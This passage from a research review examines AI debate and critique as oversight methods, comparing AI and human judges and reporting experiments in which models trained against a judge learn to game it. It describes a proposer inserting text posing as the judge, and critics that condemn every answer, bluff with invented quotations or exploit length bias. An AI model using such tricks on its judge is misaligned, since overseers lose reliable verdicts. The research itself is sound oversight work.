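If debate helps only judges above some threshold, that threshold must be one of skill at judging arguments, which neither general ability nor knowledge of the subject measures well. A threshold of general ability would explain the small models' losses, but not why GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far more capable, did not improve either. A threshold of subject knowledge would not explain why debate helped people, who knew less about these subjects than Gemma did.

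Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in capability between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. This would mean that the small models were too far below Opus 4.5 to follow its arguments, and that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to it to benefit from debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had found a similar pattern, in which debate lowered accuracy for both their weakest and their strongest judge.

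Two of the results don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it was closer to Opus 4.5, yet only GPT-5.2 improved. The two models also started with almost the same accuracy, so their gaps in knowledge were about equally large. People, who presumably had the largest gap of all, did benefit. Those who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more than the others. That is what you would expect if a larger gap helped, but the difference could be due to chance.

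To compare AI judges with people from a similar starting point, the researchers also instructed the AI judges to hold a general belief about the topic. The belief was true half the time and false half the time, which brought average accuracy before the debate down to about 50%.

| Judge | All, before and after debate | With a false general belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People (all three groups) | 48.5% to 58.6% | 28% to 44% |
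| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% to 60.1% | 3.5% to 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% to 60.9% | 17.7% to 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% to 53.8% | 6.1% to 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% to 52.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% to 50.8% | 13.1% to 8.1% |

With an assigned belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained as much accuracy from debate as people did, and GPT-4o gained 7 points. Both gains were statistically significant. GPT-5.2, the only model to improve significantly without an assigned belief, did not improve significantly with one. Debate made it less accurate when its assigned belief was false.

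Changing the instructions therefore changed which models seemed to benefit. This is hard to explain by either a threshold or a gap in ability, and the instructions are a more likely cause. They required the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been keeping to its assigned perspective rather than failing to understand the debate.

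Models were also much more confident in the beliefs they were assigned than people were in their own. Before the debate, people's confidence averaged about 60 out of 100, while the proprietary models told what to believe gave averages between 77 and 98. Asking a model about something it doesn't know would probably make it resemble an uncertain person more closely than telling it to believe something false.

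### The same accuracy but different verdicts

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), copies of GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19, with reference sources to cite. After a debate, human judges (70.1%), GPT-4o (69.8%) and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B (70.7%) were almost equally accurate, so by this measure either model could replace a human judge.

But GPT-4o and the human judges reached the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of claims if their mistakes were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so GPT-4o and people made some of the same mistakes. Because they still disagreed on about a third of the claims, similar overall scores are weak evidence that a model and a person find the same arguments convincing. The disagreement doesn't show that GPT-4o judges differently from a human, since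 two people might disagree just as often.

Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas that matched the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. Accuracy after debate rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's persona and to 77.3% when they did not. The judges with personas were more accurate than the people they imitated, but their agreement with those people after debates was 66.1%, slightly lower than without personas. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

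Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7% in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, but it was one of the small models that lost accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The debates differed because Rahman and colleagues used an older debater that could cite sources. They also compared debate with consultancy, finding Qwen 19 points more accurate with debate, whereas Carro and colleagues compared Qwen's answers with its own earlier ones.

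People's confidence was also a better indicator of whether they were right than the small models' confidence was. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident, but a developer could use those for training and discard the rest. Gemma's average confidence stayed above 93 in every version of the experiment, even where it was usually wrong.

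Combining verdicts also helped people. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 50.5% to 53.8%, and panels of seven were not significantly better. However, the researchers had told each copy what to believe, so the comparison with people is not even.

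Mixing models may recover some of the benefit. Panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models with different personas, but fell slightly in panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4. Because members of the mixed panels differed in both model and persona, it is impossible to tell from this experiment which difference helped.

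### Does judging improve with general ability?

Evidence from research proposals suggests that AI judges won't necessarily become better substitutes for people as models grow more capable. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. To get reliable labels, they had researchers discuss their disagreements before settling on final scores, and kept only labels the researchers felt strongly about. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match it on 77%.

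With only 92 pairs, a judge who guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Models have improved quickly at a related skill, designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had a separate coding agent carry out the experiments they designed. The best human experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing power (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Opus 5.5, to do equally well. Among leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

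In TasteVal, the model sees the result of each experiment before designing the next, and the final score measures how well the work turned out. In TASTE, the model has to judge plans it cannot try out, and its answers are scored against researchers' preferences, not the projects' later success. So some of the models' "mistakes" may be reasonable differences of opinion. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

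TASTE tests judges without assistance, so its scores are closer to a direct-answer baseline than to a debate result. Judges have far more room to improve on TASTE than the proprietary models had on Carro and colleagues' questions. But the kind of help Elasky and colleagues tested seems to depend on a critic that is better than the judge at telling good answers from bad ones, and even the best model tested on TASTE may not be good enough to be that critic.

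## Do critiques become more useful as the critic grows stronger?

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. If one critique can help that much, it matters how fast critiques improve as models grow stronger. The critic and the proposer are often the same model, so as critics improve, answers also become harder to fault. In that case, critiques become more useful only if critics improve faster than answers do.

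### Five models criticising summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this question. Its models read a short text and wrote a paragraph on one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the answer said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was set in a video game.

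The researchers trained five models of different strength, each on human examples of both answering and criticising. Because the models differed in more than size, they ranked the models by how well each predicted the human examples after training, rather than by number of parameters. The results therefore show what changes as models grow stronger, but not how much a model gains from being, say, ten times larger.

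Each model then criticised its own answers, and people judged whether the critiques were valid and helpful. Stronger models wrote helpful critiques more often, although their answers were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers, compared with more than 30% of the strongest models'.

The researchers also had the models criticise each other's answers, counting only answers in which people had found a flaw. Stronger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise. The first effect was larger, so models got better at criticising their own answers as they grew stronger. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the work, concludes that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing.

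Saunders and colleagues were cautious about this trend, which was less consistent on four artificial tasks with checkable answers, such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words. They had trained the models only to imitate people, and did not know whether the trend would hold with reinforcement learning. Even their best model's critiques were much less helpful than human-written ones.

They also thought that models had only recently become strong enough to criticise realistic work. When models revised their answers using their own critiques, only the large models' answers improved. Testing only small models would have suggested that such critiques were useless.

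### Inserted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-4-based critics on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug, and the researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT.

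Larger critics missed fewer of the inserted bugs, and so did critics with this special training. From a rough extrapolation, McAleese and colleagues estimate that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT. This suggests that a critic's skill depends heavily on this special training as well as on its general strength.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. Better reviewers surely exist, but these came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

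Programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. But a person had already caught each of these mistakes, so this comparison leaves out the ones that people overlook. To look for those, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference could arise because CriticGPT picked out worse answers, rather than because its critiques helped people see the problems.

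CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by generating several critiques and selecting one using a scoring formula that gave a bonus for each extra claim. A critic that finds more bugs is therefore not necessarily more useful, since it may just be making more claims.

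Their comparison across sizes is also limited, because the critics grew stronger but the code they examined did not come from correspondingly stronger models.

### Are stronger models' mistakes still harder to find?

Newer studies have tested both halves, but with verdicts instead of critiques. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged the other models' answers right or wrong after reasoning about them. The judging models caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers when stronger models had written them.

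*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for newer models marking individual steps in very hard mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the great majority of steps correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors.

Whether markers improve fast enough to compensate depends on how hard the problems are. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were generally better at marking too. On problems of medium difficulty, marking improved in proportion to solving ability. On easy problems, greater solving ability made little difference to marking, and on hard ones it seemed to help only above a threshold.

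They also used the markers as filters, keeping only the answers a marker accepted and checking how many were right. With answers from strong models, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker model, because neither raised the share of correct answers much. Someone who tested only those answers would have concluded that the marker's strength hardly matters.

The 2022 finding that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to find has therefore held up well. The more hopeful finding, that critics improve faster than answers become harder to fault, now looks less general because it may fail on hard problems. But neither of the newer studies repeats the original test, in which a critic had to explain a flaw to a person. Whether critics still improve faster among today's strongest models is untested.

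### Spotting a flaw without stating it

A model may mark an answer wrong without being able to say why, which leaves a judge with no explanation to check. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (telling whether an answer has a flaw) and critiquing (stating the flaw so that a person can confirm it).

One of their examples shows how the last two can differ. The task was to summarise the tension in a story about a couple who had been in an accident. The model's answer included the claim that the woman seemed to be holding onto some anger. The same model put the probability that this answer had any flaws at 88%. It then wrote eight critiques, and a person accepted only two. One of these was the correct objection that nothing in the story suggested the woman was angry. The six rejected critiques included a complaint that the answer ignored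 a flat tyre and a claim that the man was the angry one.

A reader shown one of the eight critiques at random would have had only a one in four chance of seeing a valid objection, even though the model had rated a flaw very likely. In this case, showing the critique that the model scored highest for helpfulness would have solved the problem, because that critique was the valid objection about the woman's anger, which scored 0.92 out of 1.

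To measure the gap more generally, the researchers had a model write two answers to each question and compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The other used a critique of each answer, with a person judging whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. On the summaries, choosing by the model's estimates gave better answers than choosing by critiques, and this gap was about the same for weak and strong models. Using the best of eight critiques narrowed the gap but did not close it. On the artificial tasks, critiques were worse than estimates for logic formulas but better for addition and reading comprehension, and there was no consistent trend as models grew stronger.

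Some of the gap may come from cases where a model guesses that an answer is flawed without having found a flaw it could state. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a particular person's writing style and guess that this person's answers often have flaws.

Later work makes it harder to treat discrimination as an upper limit on what a critic could point out. McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that such classifiers do not reliably measure everything a model can detect, and left the gap for future research.

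Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that training can also produce the opposite imbalance. They trained small critics and rewarded them when another model corrected its answer after reading the critique. The critics' suggestions improved, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. Depending on the reward, they became too reluctant or too eager to object. Xi and colleagues fixed this by first rewarding the critic for correct verdicts alone. On a set of mathematics problems, their 3-billion-parameter critic then gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time, compared with at most 69.3% after other kinds of training. The gain in final answers was much smaller, with 48.6% correct compared with at most 46.1% after other kinds of training.

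So there is no good evidence that the gap closes as models grow. Its size and even its direction vary with the task and with what the critic's training rewards.

### What people gain from the help

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped people find flaws. Some answers contained a flaw that a person had deliberately made subtle. People found 45% of these flaws when they could see eight critiques from the model, and 27% without them. Of the criticisms people submitted, 71% were valid with help and 73% without it, so they were not just accepting whatever the model suggested. But all the critiques came from the strongest model, so this test does not show whether people gain more from stronger critics.

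Later in 2022, Anthropic tested an even simpler form of help, a conversation with a chatbot. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people four-choice questions about academic and professional subjects (from a collection called MMLU) and about QuALITY's long stories. Participants had up to five minutes for each story question and could ask a 52-billion-parameter model anything they liked.

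| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best score on its own, and far higher than they scored without it. For the stories, they often asked the model for a relevant quotation and then checked the text. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the null results of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges had also benefited from quotations.

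The chatbot experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group because both scored higher alone (84% and 89%) than the model did. The results therefore apply only to people who lacked something the model could supply. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of using the chatbot worked. Even so, when the group's weighted vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

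By 2024 the critic was better than human reviewers at finding bugs, and people had become useful mostly for removing its false bug reports. McAleese and colleagues gave programmers CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. The programmers often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs. However, the editing did not clearly make the critiques better overall. On ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes, programmers preferred the edited critiques to purely human ones 60% of the time, slightly less than the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

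Finding more flaws does not always lead to better verdicts. In one experiment by McAleese and colleagues, people had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, and the critic, with one attempt at each critique, could not spot the bugs. The researchers expected stronger critics to do better. Elasky and colleagues later tested three pairs of newer models on similar problems, with an AI judge instead of a person, and found that critiques helped for one pair.

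### When the AI is already the better judge

A person who overrules a more accurate AI can make the result worse. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone, and that people add less when the AI is the better one. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people and an AI fact-checker with a search engine each judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time.

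Taking a majority vote among people raised this to 80.6%, still below the AI's 87.7%, so giving people the final say on every sentence would have lowered the score by 7 points. The researchers therefore let people decide only where the AI was unsure. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The last row of the table is derived from the published figures.

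| Sentences | People (majority vote) | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| The 280 where AI confidence was 62% or less | 71.3% | 60.5% |
| The other 1,638 | about 82% | about 92% |

People did worse on the sentences the AI was unsure about, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. Using people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off for giving one of the best results on these same sentences. However, a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

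Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of showing people the AI's findings on the difficult sentences. People deferred to the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned they might when given a persuasive explanation. Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked better, because it helped people when the AI was right without misleading them when it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

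Once people had become better at checking facts with practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. The AI had not changed, so the human judges' improvement was enough to cause this.

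## What happens when models are trained to win the judge's approval?

In almost all the experiments so far, the judge's verdicts had no effect on the models that argued. Researchers collected arguments, showed them to a judge and counted its mistakes. When a model is trained on the verdicts, it learns to make more of the kinds of argument that win approval. A format that helps a judge assess arguments from models that weren't trained this way could therefore fail once a model has had thousands of chances to learn what the judge gets wrong.

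Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that training on hidden-text questions made judges more accurate, whereas a 2023 attempt had found no clear gain. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers. Newer experiments let the model give its own answer and mainly test whether its answers improve.

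Two such experiments in 2026 trained models on mathematics, and answers improved in both. The critic learned to fool the judge in one experiment, but debate kept the judge reliable in the other. The second experiment used stronger models, though it also differed in many other ways.

### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Training can make even a very rare trick common, which best-of-N sampling cannot do. If one answer in 10,000 contained a trick that fools the judge, and each round of training doubled the trick's odds, most answers would contain it after 14 rounds.

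Tricks for winning a judge's approval also carry over easily to new questions. In a 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of their mathematics problems. Models that learned from the correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but models that learned from a judge's verdicts lost much less of the judge's approval. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

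Training can also erase the effect of a model's instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both groups argued against almost every solution. In another test, they told the model to give wrong answers. Right answers won more often, so the model gradually shifted to giving those, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. A model's behavior under a particular prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after training.

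Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for how far a judge's approval can drift from the truth. If a is the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects, then:

approval rate − a = (1 − a)f − am

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward and never showing it the correct answers. To keep accuracy low, Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first. The rate at which the model approved its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control that rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not inflate.

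Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Models that could reason before answering were right 76% to 88% of the time, and their gaps after training were only 8.6 to 12.5 points. The maximum gap from this kind of hacking is therefore smaller for a stronger model on the same problems, but it rises again on problems that model finds hard.

A critic, by contrast, wins whenever the judge rejects an answer. Training the critic can lower f by exposing wrong answers, but it can also raise m by discrediting right ones. Debate training improves the judge's verdicts only if the first effect outweighs the second.

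### Debate that kept the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the comparison condition, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In debate, it also read a critique by a second copy of the model, and training improved the model in both roles. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

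The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in one run that rewarded correct answers directly. They used that run to estimate the best result a perfect judge could have produced.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

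TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the numbers of wrong answers it rejects and accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. The measure detects hacking by either side. For example, a judge that accepts 65 of 80 right answers and rejects 15 of 20 wrong ones scores 0.49. If a proposer learns to manipulate the judge into accepting 78 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, the judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but its MCC falls to 0.29. If a critic instead manipulates the judge into rejecting 60 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.20.

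Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while its MCC fell, and the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then declined. The model had learned to add text written as if by the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these behaviours did not appear in the later solutions, and the judge continued to check the mathematics step by step. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the accuracy of the solutions levelled off near its peak.

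On new problems, peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on correct answers. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The 45% is a rough figure. Kenton and colleagues did only one training run on correct answers, and the lower end of the 95% interval for that run's peak is 75.9%. If that were the true ceiling, debate's gain would be about 66% of the gap. If debate's peak were instead at the lower end of its own interval, 73.7%, debate would have recovered only 23%. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

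The researchers think it matters more that accuracy stayed high. They could find the peak only because they knew the answers. A developer who needs an AI judge usually doesn't know the answers, so can't tell when to stop training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training examples improved the solutions and partly because the researchers made smaller updates to keep training stable.

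Showing the judge more material was not enough to get this benefit. In a preliminary experiment, the model learned to hack the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two independent solutions than when it saw only one. In the hidden-text experiments, by contrast, two consultants who could not reply to each other had produced most of debate's advantage. The tasks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a format that works at test time will still work when models are trained against the judge.

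### Debate that taught the critic to hack

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on difficult problems from a standard collection of competition mathematics. Their main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The shorter debates consisted of a solution and a critique. The longer ones added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

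With the Llama judge, training by debate produced more accurate solutions than training on the judge's verdicts alone, but less accurate than training on the correct answers. In the longer debates, however, the judge's own accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps of training, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates it also learned to save its criticism for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

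Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because training compares attempts at the same problem with each other. Suppose the critic's objections lead the judge to accept only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The judge is then wrong about most right solutions, but a right solution still earns five times the average reward of a wrong one, so the proposer learns to produce more right solutions. An unreliable judge can therefore still be useful for training as long as right solutions earn more reward on average than wrong ones.

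It is unclear whether hacking by the critic is a problem. In a post about their study, Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critique. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A critic that lies can still be useful if the proposer's answers become correct more often.

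The Qwen results are weak evidence that this is safe, though. The published curves came from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the comparison prompts. In preliminary Gemini runs without limits on critique length, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

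### Did the stronger model make the difference?

The two experiments differed in much more than the models.

| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the Qwen model itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Model could already solve most of them | Model failed more than a third at first |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens (word fragments) | Much longer |
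| Critiques | At most 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words | At most 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Training method | A standard published method | A proprietary method that updated every parameter |
| Solutions after training | More accurate | More accurate |
| Judge after training | Rejected many right answers | Remained fairly reliable |

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the problems used. They think Wells and colleagues had to hold the Qwen model back by limiting its reasoning because it had almost mastered the problems. The critic also had little left to learn about finding mistakes, because performance at judging these solutions was already near its maximum.

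Easy problems could also encourage dishonest criticism. If 90% of solutions are right, an honest critic can win only 10% of the time, and any further wins require fooling the judge. On the Gemini problems, an honest critic could at first have won more than a third of the time. This difference would explain why the Qwen critic turned to spurious attacks, but nobody has tested that explanation by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

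The strongest evidence against explaining the results by model strength comes from the preliminary runs without word limits. The Gemini critic hacked its judge in those runs too, although it was more capable than the Qwen critic and worked on harder problems. If Kenton and colleagues had published only those runs, they would have reported that debate training fails, and their result would have looked worse than the Qwen one. They now consider hacking the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

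A limit of 150 words may be too short to explain a subtle error. The limits also didn't make the critic honest. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. At 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

Judge strength seems to affect mainly how fast hacking develops. When Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model itself as the judge, it was nearly perfectly accurate at first. Like the Llama judge, it then came to reject more right answers, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. Solutions improved about equally with and without a critic because this judge hardly needed help. An experiment with only the stronger judge would therefore have shown a critic learning to mislead, but no benefit from debate in the accuracy of solutions.

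Making the critic more capable might not help much either, because a critic that can recognize a wrong solution can still fail to convince the judge. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic and used the correct answers in its reward. The critic learned quite well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the judge changed them too rarely.

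No experiment has varied only the strength of the model being trained. A useful test would be to train the Qwen model on problems it often gets wrong, with critiques limited to 100 words. If the judge stayed reliable, the design of the Gemini experiment would explain its success better than the strength of its models would.

### When does another round help?

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve problems by itself. They then compared training with no critic, with one critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's reply.

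The weakened judge was less reliable than the normal one when it read only a critique. Adding the proposer's reply made its verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate. The solutions were then nearly as accurate as those from training with the normal judge and only a critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply made no difference, because one critique was enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

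Despite the apparent conflict, this fits fairly well with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals made no measurable difference to judges of untrained models. They didn't study the effect of rebuttals during training. Their judges could also reason, and in the Gemini experiment a judge that could reason didn't benefit from the reply either.

Replies also have more to correct once the critic has been trained. Against the weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. An untrained critic has had no chance to learn that bluffing works. A reply helps when the model giving it can detect a bluff that the judge can't.

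However, the replies were poor examples of careful refutation, since the proposer also used capitals and accused the critic of various failings. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without a reply. The reply may have helped partly because it denied the critic the last word. In the Qwen experiment, the critic made the first attack and also had the last word in the longer debates, and the extra turns gave it a new way to mislead. We can't tell from these experiments how much depends on the number of rounds and how much on who speaks last.

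### Does the critic need training too?

In Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, the critic improved along with the proposer. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group studying debate as a training method, examined whether the critic needs to improve too. It used best-of-N instead of training, which let it strengthen each player separately.

For each problem, a debater model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. For debates with a reply, it also wrote 20 replies to every critique, bringing the total to about 52,500 texts per problem. A weaker judge read each complete exchange and estimated the chance that the solution was right. Working backwards, the researchers first picked the critiques that most lowered the judge's estimate for each solution, then the solutions that kept the highest estimates against those critiques.

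They calculated the effect of each choice from the whole pool instead of repeatedly drawing samples. If the solutions are ranked from worst to best according to the judge, the chance that best-of-n picks the one in position r out of N is:

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks higher than r, and the second is the chance that all of them rank lower than r. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10, so increasing n imitates stronger training, at least in its early stages.

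The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its private reasoning switched off, and the problems came from programming, formal proofs and abstract puzzles. Without a critic, choosing the proposer's solutions that most convinced the judge raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic prevented that drop. Adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs.

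Debate produced larger gains on programming and puzzles than giving the proposer extra room to think, so the gains did not come only from the models writing more. On formal proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate did.

However, choosing the critiques best at winning made no detectable difference on average compared with using a critic that just followed its prompt. The same was true with other debaters and judges, and on a second set of randomly chosen problems.

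Training the critic may still be useful despite this result. The main analysis covered only 28 problems. Heavier selection makes the estimates noisier because it relies on fewer texts from each pool, while lighter selection changes too little to have a large effect. On some problems, a stronger critic made a significant difference. The researchers consider the question open and suggest studying harder problems or putting more pressure on the proposer.

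In preliminary runs of the Gemini experiments, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues used critics that did not change during training, and the results were no better than with the judge alone. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic works only until the proposer learns what the critic misses. Selecting from 50 solutions to one problem gives the proposer far less opportunity to learn this than long training on many problems. If this explanation is right, best-of-N experiments will overstate how well fixed critics work in training.

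The judges in the best-of-N experiment also had to give their verdicts in a single token, without reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was similar in this way, which may be why a reply often helped the best-of-N judges too.

### A form of debate that small models could not learn

Some researchers have tried to prevent hacking by changing the rules of debate. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, the prover splits a claim into smaller claims and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses which to examine further, aiming for one where the estimator's probability is badly off. These rules are meant to protect an honest player from an opponent who hides a flaw where nobody can find it in reasonable time. The supporting theory assumes that both players are good at the game.

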